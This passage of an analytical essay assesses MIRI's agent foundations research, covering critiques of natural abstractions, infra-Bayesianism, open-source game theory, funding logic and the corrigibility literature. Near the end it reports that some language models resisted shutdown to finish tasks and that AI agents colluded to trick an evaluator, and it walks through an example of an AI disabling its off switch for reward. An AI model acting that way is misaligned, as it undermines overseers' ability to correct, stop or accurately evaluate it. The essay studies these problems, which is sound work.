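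Chan and colleagues confirmed both proofs, though the second still needed some technical conditions. Wentworth had hoped to connect the second theorem to redundant information, but he told them that his proof of the connection was wrong and that he was 80% sure the statement itself was false. He also said that the first theorem in his main post on redundant information had an incorrect proof sketch and might not hold. So the theorems they confirmed were not the ones the theory most needed. Wentworth had proved the Telephone theorem before he settled on redundancy as his definition, and it was no longer clear what the other theorem contributed.

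Neither theorem addresses whether different minds learn the same abstractions, or whether those abstractions come in separate pieces. Wentworth had written that it was "basically proven" that a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information that matters far away. The reviewers pointed out that his theorems set no limit on the size of the summary. Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited.

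Chan and colleagues also criticised Wentworth's informal style. They argued that vague claims are harder to refute than precise ones, because a critic has to refute every version of the claim instead of finding one counterexample. In his post on redundant information, Wentworth had written that he would ignore some subtleties and hope a mathematician would clean them up later, but none had. Chan and colleagues were the first to prove his two main theorems in full, about a year and a half after the theorems became public. Wentworth replied that researchers should add formality only once they know which formality is right, and that academics put too much effort into making their work defensible.

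Wentworth's policy makes sense for a researcher still looking for the right definitions. It is harder to reconcile with his public statement that the core theory was "80% nailed down", because readers could not check that figure without doing the missing mathematics.

Nate Soares published a shorter and harsher review of Wentworth's research in the same month. His clearest example concerns Wentworth's argument that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. An alien offers Alice and Bob a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, then another in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Wentworth had argued that a market of Alice and Bob would refuse both trades, because each has a loser, and so would miss a guaranteed gain. Soares replied that if Alice and Bob can reason well, they will accept both trades and each end up $2 richer. If there might be only one trade,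 they can agree beforehand to share the profit.

Wentworth changed his mind only after Soares, who had failed several times to make the point in abstract terms, reduced the argument to an example with two people and two trades. In 2016, Soares had been on the other side, explaining why reviewers misunderstood MIRI. This time he questioned Wentworth during a delayed journey of about 36 hours and still couldn't follow the mathematics well enough to finish the review he had planned. His difficulty gives some support to MIRI's old complaint that outsiders need a great deal of conversation to understand its work. But Soares was sympathetic, had worked on the same problem and had plenty of conversation, and he still found the technical results "oversold and underwhelming".

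### Definitions that fit real cases

Wentworth defines redundant information as what survives repeated forgetting. The процedure starts with a system described by many variables. Each round picks one variable, discards its value and draws a new one at random, conditional on the other variables. Any information about the original system that remains after many rounds must have been present in more than one place. The velocity of one atom in a gear is soon lost, but the rotation speed survives because it can still be inferred from the other atoms.

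Whether information is redundant depends on the choice of variables. Chan and colleagues imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Either particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But one can also describe the pair by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so that information is no longer redundant.

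Wentworth replied that physics is local, which gives a strong reason to describe the world by small neighbouring patches and not to mix distant ones. One reviewer doubted that this was enough, because physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass, and many small changes of description can add up to a large one. A later essay on a forum for effective altruists made the related objection that even with heat and temperature, the textbook case of a good abstraction, someone has to choose which details to blur together.

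The theorems were also about infinitely long chains or infinitely many variables. Most of the abstractions people care about are useful only at moderate distances. A person a few feet from a gear can see how fast it turns, but that information is lost in the noise in another galaxy. In the whispering game, a listener three steps away knows quite a lot, but the theorem guarantees only that the amount eventually settles.

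Soares thought this flaw was fatal. He had once hoped for a similar theory, based on the example of a gas in a box. To predict one particle's velocity in the distant future, even a superintelligence must either simulate the whole gas exactly or fall back on the average energy. He wanted to know whether "window" was the same kind of concept. Wentworth's theorem couldn't help, because it needed infinitely many variables and "There are only finitely many windows!" Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that he had been working on finite systems for months, and later admitted that this work was harder than he had expected.

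John Wentworth and David Lorell have since developed a definition that works for finite systems. A "natural latent" of two variables X₁ and X₂ is a quantity Λ that meets two conditions. Λ can be worked out from either variable alone, and once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

Suppose one mind uses Λ and another uses its own natural latent, Γ. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Γ, but each still determines Λ. Anything that each of two independent variables determines must be constant, so Λ is fixed once Γ is known. By the same argument, Γ is fixed once Λ is known, so the two minds have the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions for cases where the conditions nearly hold.

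This is a much better answer to the objection about infinity than the Telephone theorem, and it supports the idea that different minds could share abstractions. But it still depends on the choice of variables. Which side of the line the particles are on can be a natural latent of their two positions, but not of their centre of mass and the distance between them, because the side can't be worked out from the distance. The argument also assumes that both minds already use natural latents, and whether brains and neural networks do so is a separate question.

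Two minds with the same information may store it in forms that neither can translate. Chan and colleagues compare this to a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The coded message contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. Wentworth "totally" agreed with this criticism and said he was mainly working on it at the time. A later reader suggested that the theory needs to address how minds learn, including which abstractions they can pick up from limited data and computing power.

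Soares had a more basic worry that if the concept "window" consists of what other windows reveal about a given one, someone must first decide which objects are windows. A reader of the later work on natural latents raised a similar problem and contrasted it with the history of thermodynamics, where physicists started from the observation that heat moves things and reached their abstractions last.

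### Contact with trained networks

Wentworth described his hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and he originally developed the theory to make that claim testable. He wanted a tool that would find the abstractions in any system, so that he could compare those of neural networks with those of people. The obvious calculation is far too large, since describing 20 patches of a wooden chair, each with ten possible states, takes a table with 10²⁰ entries. The theorems were supposed to lead to shortcuts for this calculation.

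In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth was optimistic about running experiments soon, but Chan and colleagues found no major test by March 2023. Wentworth said he had run some fairly simple experiments the previous summer, on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He used experiments to find the right answer quickly and did not try to make them convincing to others. He added that the details still open were exactly those where it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing.

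Other researchers had meanwhile found mixed evidence on whether separately trained networks learn the same things. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal features. But Chan, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda trained networks of the same design on the same mathematical task and found that they learned different representations in different orders. Supporters of Wentworth's work have since pointed to growing similarities between the internal representations of different AI models. One sceptic warned that this might not be the same claim as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Another asked what would count as strong evidence against the hypothesis if examples of systems with different abstractions did not. Chan and colleagues' nine claims help here, because an experiment can refute one without refuting the others.

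Wentworth had written that theory running ahead of practice was a possible warning sign. A critic reminded readers of this in 2025, after an attempt to turn the theory quickly into a useful product had failed. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, someone from the project replied that anyone applying the theory directly to today's language models was probably "very deeply confused". That may be correct, but it rules out the systems on which outsiders could most easily test the theory.

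Altair opened his essay *Agent foundations* by admitting that the ideas were not well communicated and asking readers to help him understand the ideas better. He wrote that when people ask about experiments, it feels as if they were asking why he hasn't soldered together a prototype. In a comment on the essay, one critic found this explanation deeply unsatisfying, like virtually every other attempt to explain agent foundations, and suspected that the fault lay with the subject rather than the writers.

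The critic mainly argued that people remember the pure mathematics that later turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that never did, so a theory's elegance is weak evidence that it will be useful. Another participant answered that most experiments lead nowhere either, and that reasoning alone has produced important ideas, such as Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes were made of an irregular crystal. The critic replied that experiments are supposed to eliminate ideas, and that scientists needed them to find out which theories were right. On this view, a researcher who can't imagine a relevant experiment has no way to discover that a theory is wrong.

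Altair thought the critic had read too much into his remark. He meant that writing code to train networks had no bearing on his work at the time. He constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality, and he planned to look for concrete applications once he had a theory that made strong claims. After a little over three years he didn't have one, and he thought it might take a few more. He would consider the work a success if it produced a theory of agency in general that made testable predictions about current and near-future systems. A commenter who had compared the field to string theory asked to see such predictions and doubted they would come.

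Altair and the critic therefore agree that the theory must eventually be tested against evidence, but the critic wants evidence sooner than Altair does, to help choose between approaches. Evaluators can't test a theory that doesn't exist yet, but Altair could publish the assumptions he worries about and explain why he kept or dropped them, which would give outsiders something to judge in the meantime. The critic also proposed a good question for testing any theory of agency: in which respects do people and AI models behave like ideal agents, and in which do they not?

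The critic had quoted an older argument by Richard Ngo against treating intelligence like physics. Ngo had written that searching for a simple rule works for planets but not for questions such as what makes people happy, where progress comes from trial and error. In the 2025 discussion, Ngo said he had changed his position dramatically and now endorsed something very close to the view he had criticised.

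A participant with a background in academic mathematics offered some evidence from real networks. In 2025, Peter Bloem reported that language models predict text better if they first train on a task similar to Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction. This is closer to applying Solomonoff's theory to a real system than anything Dewey knew of in 2017, when he found no case of anyone doing so. However, the participant called the connection very loose, and the training improves a system's abilities without explaining how it might fail.

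### Clearer concepts

Some evaluators give credit for research that clarifies a confusing question, even if nobody can use the answer yet. Wentworth justifies studying abstraction partly in this way. To explain what it means for an AI to share human values, we have to say what those values are about. People care about music and apples, not directly about the quantum states of particles, so an exact account of values seems to need an exact account of those higher-level things.

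Chan and colleagues found this plausible but were not sure that abstraction had to come first. People did a great deal of useful work with probability without measure theory, which mathematicians use to define exactly what a probability is. Wentworth answered that the need to start with abstraction becomes clear only to people who have repeatedly tried and failed to solve problems in agent foundations. He may be right, but an evaluator can hardly spend years on the research before deciding whether it deserves support.

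He also hoped that a theory of abstraction would provide a test for good definitions, as proofs do for mathematical claims, so that researchers could settle disputes about what "agency" or "optimiser" should mean. Such a test would also be very valuable to evaluators, since the 2016 reviewers had complained mostly about definitions. Chan and colleagues thought this was unlikely to work, partly because the theory was designed for physical objects like trees, while concepts such as agency are more like mathematical ideas.

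The reviewers' division of the work on natural abstractions into nine claims probably did more for clarity than any of the proofs. One reviewer was later proudest of this part, because it lets readers see which claims are obviously true, which are daring and which have a theorem behind them. The same reviewer was less sure that the critique had been useful. It was meant to correct an overly rosy picture among newcomers to AI safety, but interest in the subject soon declined anyway. Wentworth was writing less about it and had stopped mentoring in a training programme for new researchers, and other topics had become popular. The reviewer also regretted spending so much effort on completeness and so little on the main disagreement, that Wentworth's public writing was far more optimistic than the evidence allowed.

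### Surveys of the whole field

Surveys compare agent foundations with the rest of alignment research, but their writers can spend only a few hours on each programme. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland spent about 75 hours on the 24 groups and projects in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), or roughly three hours each. Larsen wrote most of the survey, including most of the opinions, during a training programme in which Wentworth mentored him. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its 2025 review.

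| Programme | Larsen's opinion in 2022 | Works listed by Arb Research in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (MIRI's in 2022, the whole field in 2025) | Clarifies basic questions, probably too late to matter | 10 |
| Natural abstractions | Promising | 10 |
| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, including infra-Bayesianism | Under 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time | 6 |

Larsen's main criterion was whether a theory could connect with deep learning before anyone built human-level AI, which he expected in about ten years. He called the research of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski at MIRI "wonderful work on deconfusing fundamental questions of agency", but doubted that it would connect with deep learning in time.

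Larsen gave his most detailed assessment to Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian learner is guaranteed to learn well only if one of its hypotheses describes the world correctly. Because the world contains the learner, a complete hypothesis would have to include a full model of the learner. Kosoy's theory allows incomplete hypotheses, such as one that describes the weather but leaves open what other people will do. The agent then prepares for the worst of the remaining possibilities. Larsen thought this solved a central problem of embedded agency.

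Kosoy has also used the theory to propose a way to align an AI. The AI would identify the agents that existed before it, set aside those that are too powerful or not human-like, work out what the rest want, and pursue a combination of those goals. Larsen noted that nobody had shown whether a trained system would adopt this aim. He also objected to the theory's strange implication that the AI must prefer a world with more computations running, even if some involve suffering.

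Larsen thought that if alignment requires a formal understanding of AI systems, infra-Bayesianism was "by far the most promising research direction" he and Lifland knew of. But he gave it less than a 10% chance of connecting with deep learning in time. Dewey's 10% for MIRI's research in 2017 is similar, but Dewey assumed that the theory was already mature. Larsen's figure is low mainly because of the deadline, and he wrote that he would be much more optimistic if there were more time. Lifland was also sceptical of game theory and decision theory as a way to align AI, even though he expected advanced AI to take 25 to 30 years, which should favour slow theoretical work.

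Arb Research mostly left its own opinions out of its entries, which state how the work is supposed to help, which standard alignment problems it addresses, who does it and who pays for it. The entries also link to papers and critiques. For agent foundations, Arb describes the proposed route to safety but not how likely it is to succeed. The researchers hope to find out what any well-aligned agent must be like, whatever it is made of, prove which designs are impossible, and eventually design systems that stay safe when they examine and change themselves.

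The two surveys also show how much the balance of the field has changed. In 2022, MIRI had 11 research staff and OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers. In 2025, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people were working on adjusting the behaviour of trained models, and ten or fewer on each of the theoretical programmes near agent foundations. It listed 44 works on a single method for finding concepts inside neural networks, more than it listed for agent foundations, natural abstractions and Kosoy's agenda combined.

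These counts depend on what the reviewers could find and check quickly. AE Studio, one of the groups reviewed, reported that the review gave the wrong titles for three of its works and listed a critique against it that did not exist. Arb Research also acknowledged that it tries to include early work that is hard to explain but generally fails, and mostly captures problems people can already write papers about. Much agent foundations work involves trying to turn vague problems into ones people can write papers about, so the lists probably miss a larger share of it than of the experimental work.

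## The track record judged by later events

The evaluations from 2016 and 2017 were partly forecasts, and as of late 2026 there is some evidence about how they turned out. The easiest evidence to find is about ideas that MIRI stated early and other researchers later used.

### Concepts that others took up

The value alignment problem is how to give an AI system goals that match what people want. In 2016, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had done much to publicise and sharpen this problem, and Open Philanthropy's advisers and staff broadly agreed that MIRI should get some support in recognition. Others had discussed the dangers of advanced AI earlier, it thought, but MIRI had written about this particular problem at more length. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on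 it in case others associated them with MIRI. The number of people who now work on alignment is therefore a poor measure of MIRI's influence, since some of them might have started sooner if someone else had made the case.

MIRI was writing about value alignment by 2001, but the agent foundations agenda dates from 2014, so any credit MIRI deserves for recognizing the problem early did not come from proving theorems under that agenda.

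The evidence is better for corrigibility, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong published "Corrigibility" in 2015. An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose an AI system gets 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone presses its off switch first, which has a 50% chance of happening. It can disable the switch, but would lose 1 point. It averages 5 points if it leaves the switch alone and gets 9 if it disables it, so it disables it. If the designers instead award 12 points for being switched off, the system presses the switch itself. If they award exactly 10, it has no reason to disable the switch or press it. But if the switch breaks and repairing it would take away 1 point, the system has no reason to repair it either. Armstrong's early proposals worked roughly like the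 version that awards exactly 10.

Researchers outside MIRI still start from the 2015 paper. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates five requirements from it, including that the system should shut down when asked, have no incentive to prevent or cause a shutdown, and build only successors that obey the same command. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) credits Soares and his co-authors with the original framing but changes it so that any request to shut down can take the place of the button and the requirement applies only in specified circumstances. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had kept the rule against causing a shutdown in his own narrower version, but the 2026 paper drops it because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

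This is stronger evidence of influence than a citation count, because later papers use the 2015 requirements to state their own problem, but it doesn't show that the 2015 paper solved anything. Ten years later, Hudson wrote in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) that the literature still didn't specify goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. In Hudson's own proposal, the AI looks only one step ahead and pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block changes to its goals without penalty. It gains nothing by blocking a change, because that predicted reward already assumes the change is blocked. Hudson tested this in small simulated grid worlds and, through written instructions, on language models.

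A participant in a later online discussion found the early corrigibility results unimpressive because people had tried a few hacks that hadn't worked. Yudkowsky would count those failures as progress, as he did the failure of Armstrong's first proposal for the off switch. Either way, MIRI gets credit here for posing a problem. The papers that Open Philanthropy's reviewers read did not include the corrigibility work, so its later popularity is compatible with their low opinion of most of those papers.

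Learned optimisation, the idea from Hubinger and his co-authors that training can produce a model with goals of its own, is closer to the core of agent foundations. It overlaps with the worry in *Embedded Agency* that an agent's parts may work against each other. By 2021 AI safety researchers had a usual term for such models, but there is less evidence that the idea spread further. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) cites the original paper, but its author also thanks Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote that paper, and Rubi Hudson, who wrote the paper on corrigibility. A citation within such a small circle doesn't show much about the wider field.

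### What MIRI did with its own research

MIRI's leaders knew more about their research than any outsider and had reason to judge it favorably, so their decisions to stop parts of it are informative. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares described the undisclosed research that had begun in 2017. He had hoped to find practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small adjustments that reduce its errors. He wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong, but he said progress had been too slow given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive.

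At least one reader concluded that MIRI was giving up its current approach to agent foundations. A MIRI employee replied that work on the original agenda was continuing, and that MIRI was scaling back only the directions it had started in 2017. The failure of the 2017 directions is therefore weak evidence about logical induction or MIRI's work on decision theory. It is more relevant to donors who had to value research they couldn't read. Anyone who assumed that this research was as good as MIRI's earlier papers probably overestimated it. But a single failure can't show that the odds were bad from the start, and since Soares couldn't identify the cause, outsiders had little to learn from it.

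The agent foundations team lasted a few years longer. In its strategy update for 2024, MIRI (2024) put policy and communications ahead of research. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while politicians and the public had been more receptive than it expected. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they anticipated. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the time until roughly human-level general-purpose AI was nine years.

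The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) wrote in its newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". MIRI had considered hosting the researchers as an independent group with separate funding, but decided to part ways. It called some of their work "stellar".

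One reader thought the explanation was incomplete. MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to AI development, and the benefit of a halt is the extra time for research, so the reader asked why MIRI would stop funding research that could use the time. A MIRI staff member answered that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, although the staff member thought it was good that the field existed. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research. Apparently, short deadlines were only part of the reason, and MIRI's leaders also preferred other uses of the money. That makes the closure somewhat worse news for the agenda than the newsletter suggests.

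Demski (2024) described the closure from the team's side in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision process and then on applying for grants and jobs. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research, and he intended to. His main programme is about when an agent that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, which is also the question that motivated Fallenstein and Kumar's paper.

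Demski also felt somewhat burned out by secret research. He thought secrecy slowed the work significantly because it removed the feedback that public research gets, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. The idea had always been that "something would happen" if the researchers found something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. His account fits the possibility that MIRI's undisclosed work suffered from the way MIRI organised it, though he doesn't say how much he knew about the project Soares described.

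Vanessa Kosoy, whose research MIRI had supported, argued that people had drawn the wrong conclusion from MIRI's retreat. MIRI had pioneered agent foundations, so when it "essentially declared defeat", many assumed that any similar research would fail too. She thought MIRI's extreme pessimism also discouraged people from trying. She argued that they might as well assume MIRI was wrong, since everyone was doomed anyway if it was right.

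Kosoy thought MIRI had made important progress but missed the chance to do much more. She blamed poor organisation, a degree of groupthink, and a habit of ignoring earlier research in learning theory, complexity theory and control theory. She pointed out that the 2016 reviews had already criticised this habit, so on this point at least, a researcher from within the field agreed with the reviewers.

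Kosoy has a stake in this because she leads a research programme that needs recruits and might suffer from MIRI's reputation. She also said that she had mostly not felt comfortable criticising MIRI while it paid her, although it never pressured her to keep quiet, which is a good reason to discount public praise from anyone on a group's payroll. She seems right in her main argument that MIRI's failure is evidence against its methods, and against other programmes to the extent that they share them. In a separate discussion, someone pointed out that MIRI's leaders still had money for technical research and chose not to spend it, and argued that their experience deserved some weight. Another participant replied that MIRI's own earlier work probably wouldn't yield much, but that natural abstractions and several other theories were still promising.

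A MIRI employee gave a kinder assessment during MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, after a potential donor asked which past projects had been great successes and how anyone could tell. Offering a personal opinion, the employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that it had done a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. Nobody answered the second question. The employee also thought that an ambitious research push had been "absolutely the right bet", even though it resulted in essentially nothing. A bet can be right and still fail, but a donor who hears that both the successes and the failures were good bets has no way to tell whether MIRI chooses its bets well.

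### Later uses of the mathematics

If the field's ideas have become foundational, they should appear in work on current AI. Some did in 2025 and 2026, though mostly in idealised or very small systems.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent based on Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. Suppose one option always pays $4 and another pays either $10 or nothing, and the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities. An ordinary Bayesian agent might assume even odds, value the second option at $5, and take it. An infra-Bayesian agent considers only the second option's worst case, which is nothing, so it takes the $4.

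More exactly, the agent stores a set of evaluators and judges a plan by the least favourable one:

value of a plan = the smallest λE[f] + b in the set.

Here E[f] is the reward the plan can expect under one probability distribution, λ is the weight of that distribution, and b is a constant. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent adds the reward it had expected in them to b instead of discarding it, so that no observation gives it a reason to abandon a plan that was best beforehand.

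The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard learning agents, meaning that its results were closer to those of the best possible policy when conditions were least favourable. That would be expected of an agent designed for the worst case, so the experiment mainly shows that the theory can be implemented as a program. The agent also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, but so would an agent that followed evidential decision theory. Both tests had few outcomes and an environment without changing states, so they are weak evidence against Larsen's doubt in 2022 that infra-Bayesianism would connect with deep learning in time.

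Another line of work continues the research on programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled what happens when two such programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, play each other, a problem that Andrew Critch and his co-authors had left open in 2022. Both programs can search only for proofs up to a fixed length. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

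The solution swaps the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere:

1. The logic treats the two words as bare labels, so every valid proof is still valid after the swap and has the same length.
2. The swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot and CupodBot into DupocBot. The same two programs are still playing each other, but each now makes the opposite of the other's original move.
3. One of them must therefore cooperate while the other defects.
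4. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it would first need a proof that CupodBot cooperates too, and the logic proves only true statements.

DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. The result holds for the logic Duclaux and colleagues chose, whereas Critch and his co-authors had listed only some properties the logic should have.

Duclaux and colleagues also put the whole theory into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The humans wrote the definitions and decided what to prove, and agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code in about two months. Some pairings are still undecided. For example, one program may cooperate only because its search for a proof fails, and nobody knows whether its opponent can always prove this failure within the same length limit.

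Other researchers have studied the same game without the proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to read an opponent's program and infer what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write the competing programs themselves, and some programs analyse the opponent's code and adapt to it. Both papers connect the subject to trained models, but neither depends on MIRI's theorems. The basic idea of programs that condition their moves on each other's code comes from the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, who published it in 2004.

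It is also hard to say how much credit logical induction deserves for *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which proposes to train language models so that no one can construct a set of bets that the model would accept and be certain to lose. The paper cites *Logical Induction*, and both works test beliefs by whether a trader could exploit them. But philosophers used such bets to argue for the laws of probability long before MIRI existed, so the citation alone doesn't show that the new method needed MIRI's result.

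None of these five works uses a theory of ideal reasoning to explain or fix a problem in a large trained model, the kind of case Dewey looked for in 2017. They do show that some of the theory is now concrete enough to run as a program or pass a proof checker, whereas very little of it was in 2016.

### How the forecasts have fared

| Forecast | What it assumed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
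| Open Philanthropy's advisers (2016): the work is especially unlikely to be useful | Deep learning produces transformative AI within 20 years | Deep learning is the leading method, and the period runs to 2036 |
| Dewey (2017): learning from humans is more promising | Nothing about whether HRAD matures | Developers use human feedback widely, but it gives no guarantee of safety |
| Dewey (2017): HRAD has about a 10% chance of helping significantly | HRAD has matured | HRAD has not matured |

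The advisers' forecast looks accurate so far. The language models that wrote most of the Lean proofs were built with deep learning and did not require a theory of logical uncertainty. MIRI's leaders came to doubt that agent foundations would produce significant results in time, which is close to what the advisers had said eight years earlier. However, the advisers were forecasting usefulness, and they could be right even if MIRI was right that people need such a theory, because the theory could arrive too late or not fit the systems people build.

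Dewey's preference for learning from humans has also held up well in one respect. Developers now routinely train language models on human judgements of their answers. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to produce answers the second model scores highly. The method works with the systems companies were going to build anyway, as Dewey expected.

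The main weakness of such training is that it doesn't guarantee that obeying the off switch will take priority when it conflicts with the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* argues that this is because the training collapses every norm into a single learned score. If a model has learned to value obedience at 3 points and a finished task at 5, it will finish the task. Some evidence supports this worry. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported in 2026 that unfinished tasks led some leading language models to resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which cites both their paper and the 2015 paper on corrigibility, offers a way to turn any record of an AI agent's actions into a test of how it responds to shutdown.

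Duclaux and colleagues mention another case, reported by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

MIRI's supporters can say it foresaw this kind of behaviour. The employee who praised the agent foundations team wrote that MIRI's predictions about deception and goals that only roughly match what people want were coming true. They added that deep learning makes alignment harder because developers don't design these systems piece by piece or understand how they work. A critic answered that convincing forecasts of catastrophe would have to rest on the details of how real AI systems work. Another commenter quoted a book review that made the similar point that Yudkowsky had admitted he was wrong to see little potential in deep learning, but had kept the same conclusions after the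 technology changed. The employee replied that the type of AI had never been central to the argument.

If the type of AI was never central to MIRI's case for worrying, the success of deep learning doesn't refute that case, but it doesn't support MIRI's proposed remedy either. A model that resists shutdown shows that the shutdown problem described in 2015 is real, but not that logical uncertainty or decision theory will help solve it.

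The failures aren't a clean test of Dewey's alternative either. Current models learn from human feedback, as he wanted, but developers also reward them for completing tasks, which could encourage a model to resist interruption. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes applying Dewey's preferred method to MIRI's problem by training language models specifically to accept correction, with feedback from both people and AI systems. If this worked, it could be taken as support both for Dewey's view that learning from humans is enough and for MIRI's claim to have identified what the models needed to learn.

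Dewey's 10% estimate for HRAD can't be scored, because it was conditional on a mature theory and nobody has produced one. AI could still help produce it. When MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024, a supporter argued that someone should continue the research so that it would be ready when AI could speed it up. The Lean project suggests that proofs now take much less work to write and check. But humans still chose the project's definitions, and the 2016 reviewers' main complaint had been about definitions.

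## How funders justify grants to a neglected approach

Most outsiders who evaluated agent foundations thought it had only a small chance of making AI safer, but several still wanted someone to fund it, mainly because hardly anyone else would. An extra $100,000 makes much more difference to a field of ten people than to a field of five hundred. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money, often use this argument and have a formula for it.

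### The formula and its assumptions

Holden Karnofsky started comparing causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013, in the project that became Open Philanthropy. Cotton-Barratt, who later donated to MIRI, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours adopted it. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives these definitions:

- Importance is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
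- Tractability is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources that comes from one extra dollar or person.

Multiplying the three makes the percentages cancel:

(good / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar) = good / extra dollar.

The result is true of any cause because it follows from the definitions. To learn anything from it, a donor has to assume how returns change as a field grows. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so increasing funding from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as increasing it from $10 million to $20 million. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to the money already spent.

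Suppose two approaches would do equal good if they succeeded, and the value of an extra dollar for each is proportional to its chance of success divided by the money already spent on it.

| Approach | Chance of success | Already spent | Chance per $1 million spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected | 10% | $2 million | 0.05 |
| Established | 50% | $50 million | 0.01 |
| Neglected, if neglect is a bad sign | 2% | $2 million | 0.01 |

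The established approach is five times as likely to succeed, but it has had 25 times as much money, so a dollar does five times as much good in the neglected one. If the neglect is evidence that the approach is unpromising, its advantage shrinks. The advantage disappears when the neglected approach has a 2% chance of success, and below that a dollar does more good in the established one.

The same arithmetic can give silly answers. If someone has spent $10 on an idea with a one-in-a-million chance, the last column comes to 0.1, which beats both approaches in the table. Any idea that nobody has worked on scores well by this method, so a donor still has to estimate whether the idea is any good.

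That estimate is the weak point for agent foundations. Dewey's 10% for a mature theory would belong in the first row, but a one-in-five chance of the theory maturing in time would move it to the last row, where the advantage disappears.

Returns may also not diminish at all. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were unimpressive alone, and led to logical induction only because MIRI had both. In research like this, early work can make later work more valuable, so a donor might do better to fund a lot of it or none. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work changes the value of more work and also allows for constant and increasing returns. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the 80,000 Hours version of the formula, argues that effective altruists prize neglectedness with very little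 justification. This criticism seems fair when a funder cites neglect without saying whether it expects returns to diminish, stay constant or increase.

### Why so few people do the work

How far neglect should count against an approach depends on what good approaches usually look like from outside. Suppose a donor would give an approach a 10% chance of success before learning how many people work on it, and that hopeless approaches always stay neglected. If good approaches attract a crowd four times out of five, the absence of a crowd lowers the estimate to about 2%:

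(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2%.

If good approaches attract a crowd only one time in five, the estimate falls to about 8%, and a dollar still does four times as much good in the neglected approach as in the established one. The donor therefore needs to know why researchers stay away. (A donor should also make this correction only once. Dewey's 10% already took account of HRAD's lack of advocates among AI researchers.)

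Soares's explanation concerned MIRI's choice of questions rather than quality. MIRI expected to make more difference on questions that don't fit the established methods and subfields of computer science, because some deep problems might be "ill-suited to the standard methods" without being especially hard. He thought MIRI's most interesting results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", such as Critch's use of Löb's theorem in game theory. He said the awkward fit with academia was part of the reason for a nonprofit to do the research.

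This is a plausible account of why a mathematician building a career would avoid the subject. It also implies a limit on how much money the subject can use, which Soares didn't mention. If MIRI's advantage was that nobody had looked at these branches before, the first few researchers would find most of the easy results, so the case for funding a small team would be much stronger than the case for funding a large one.

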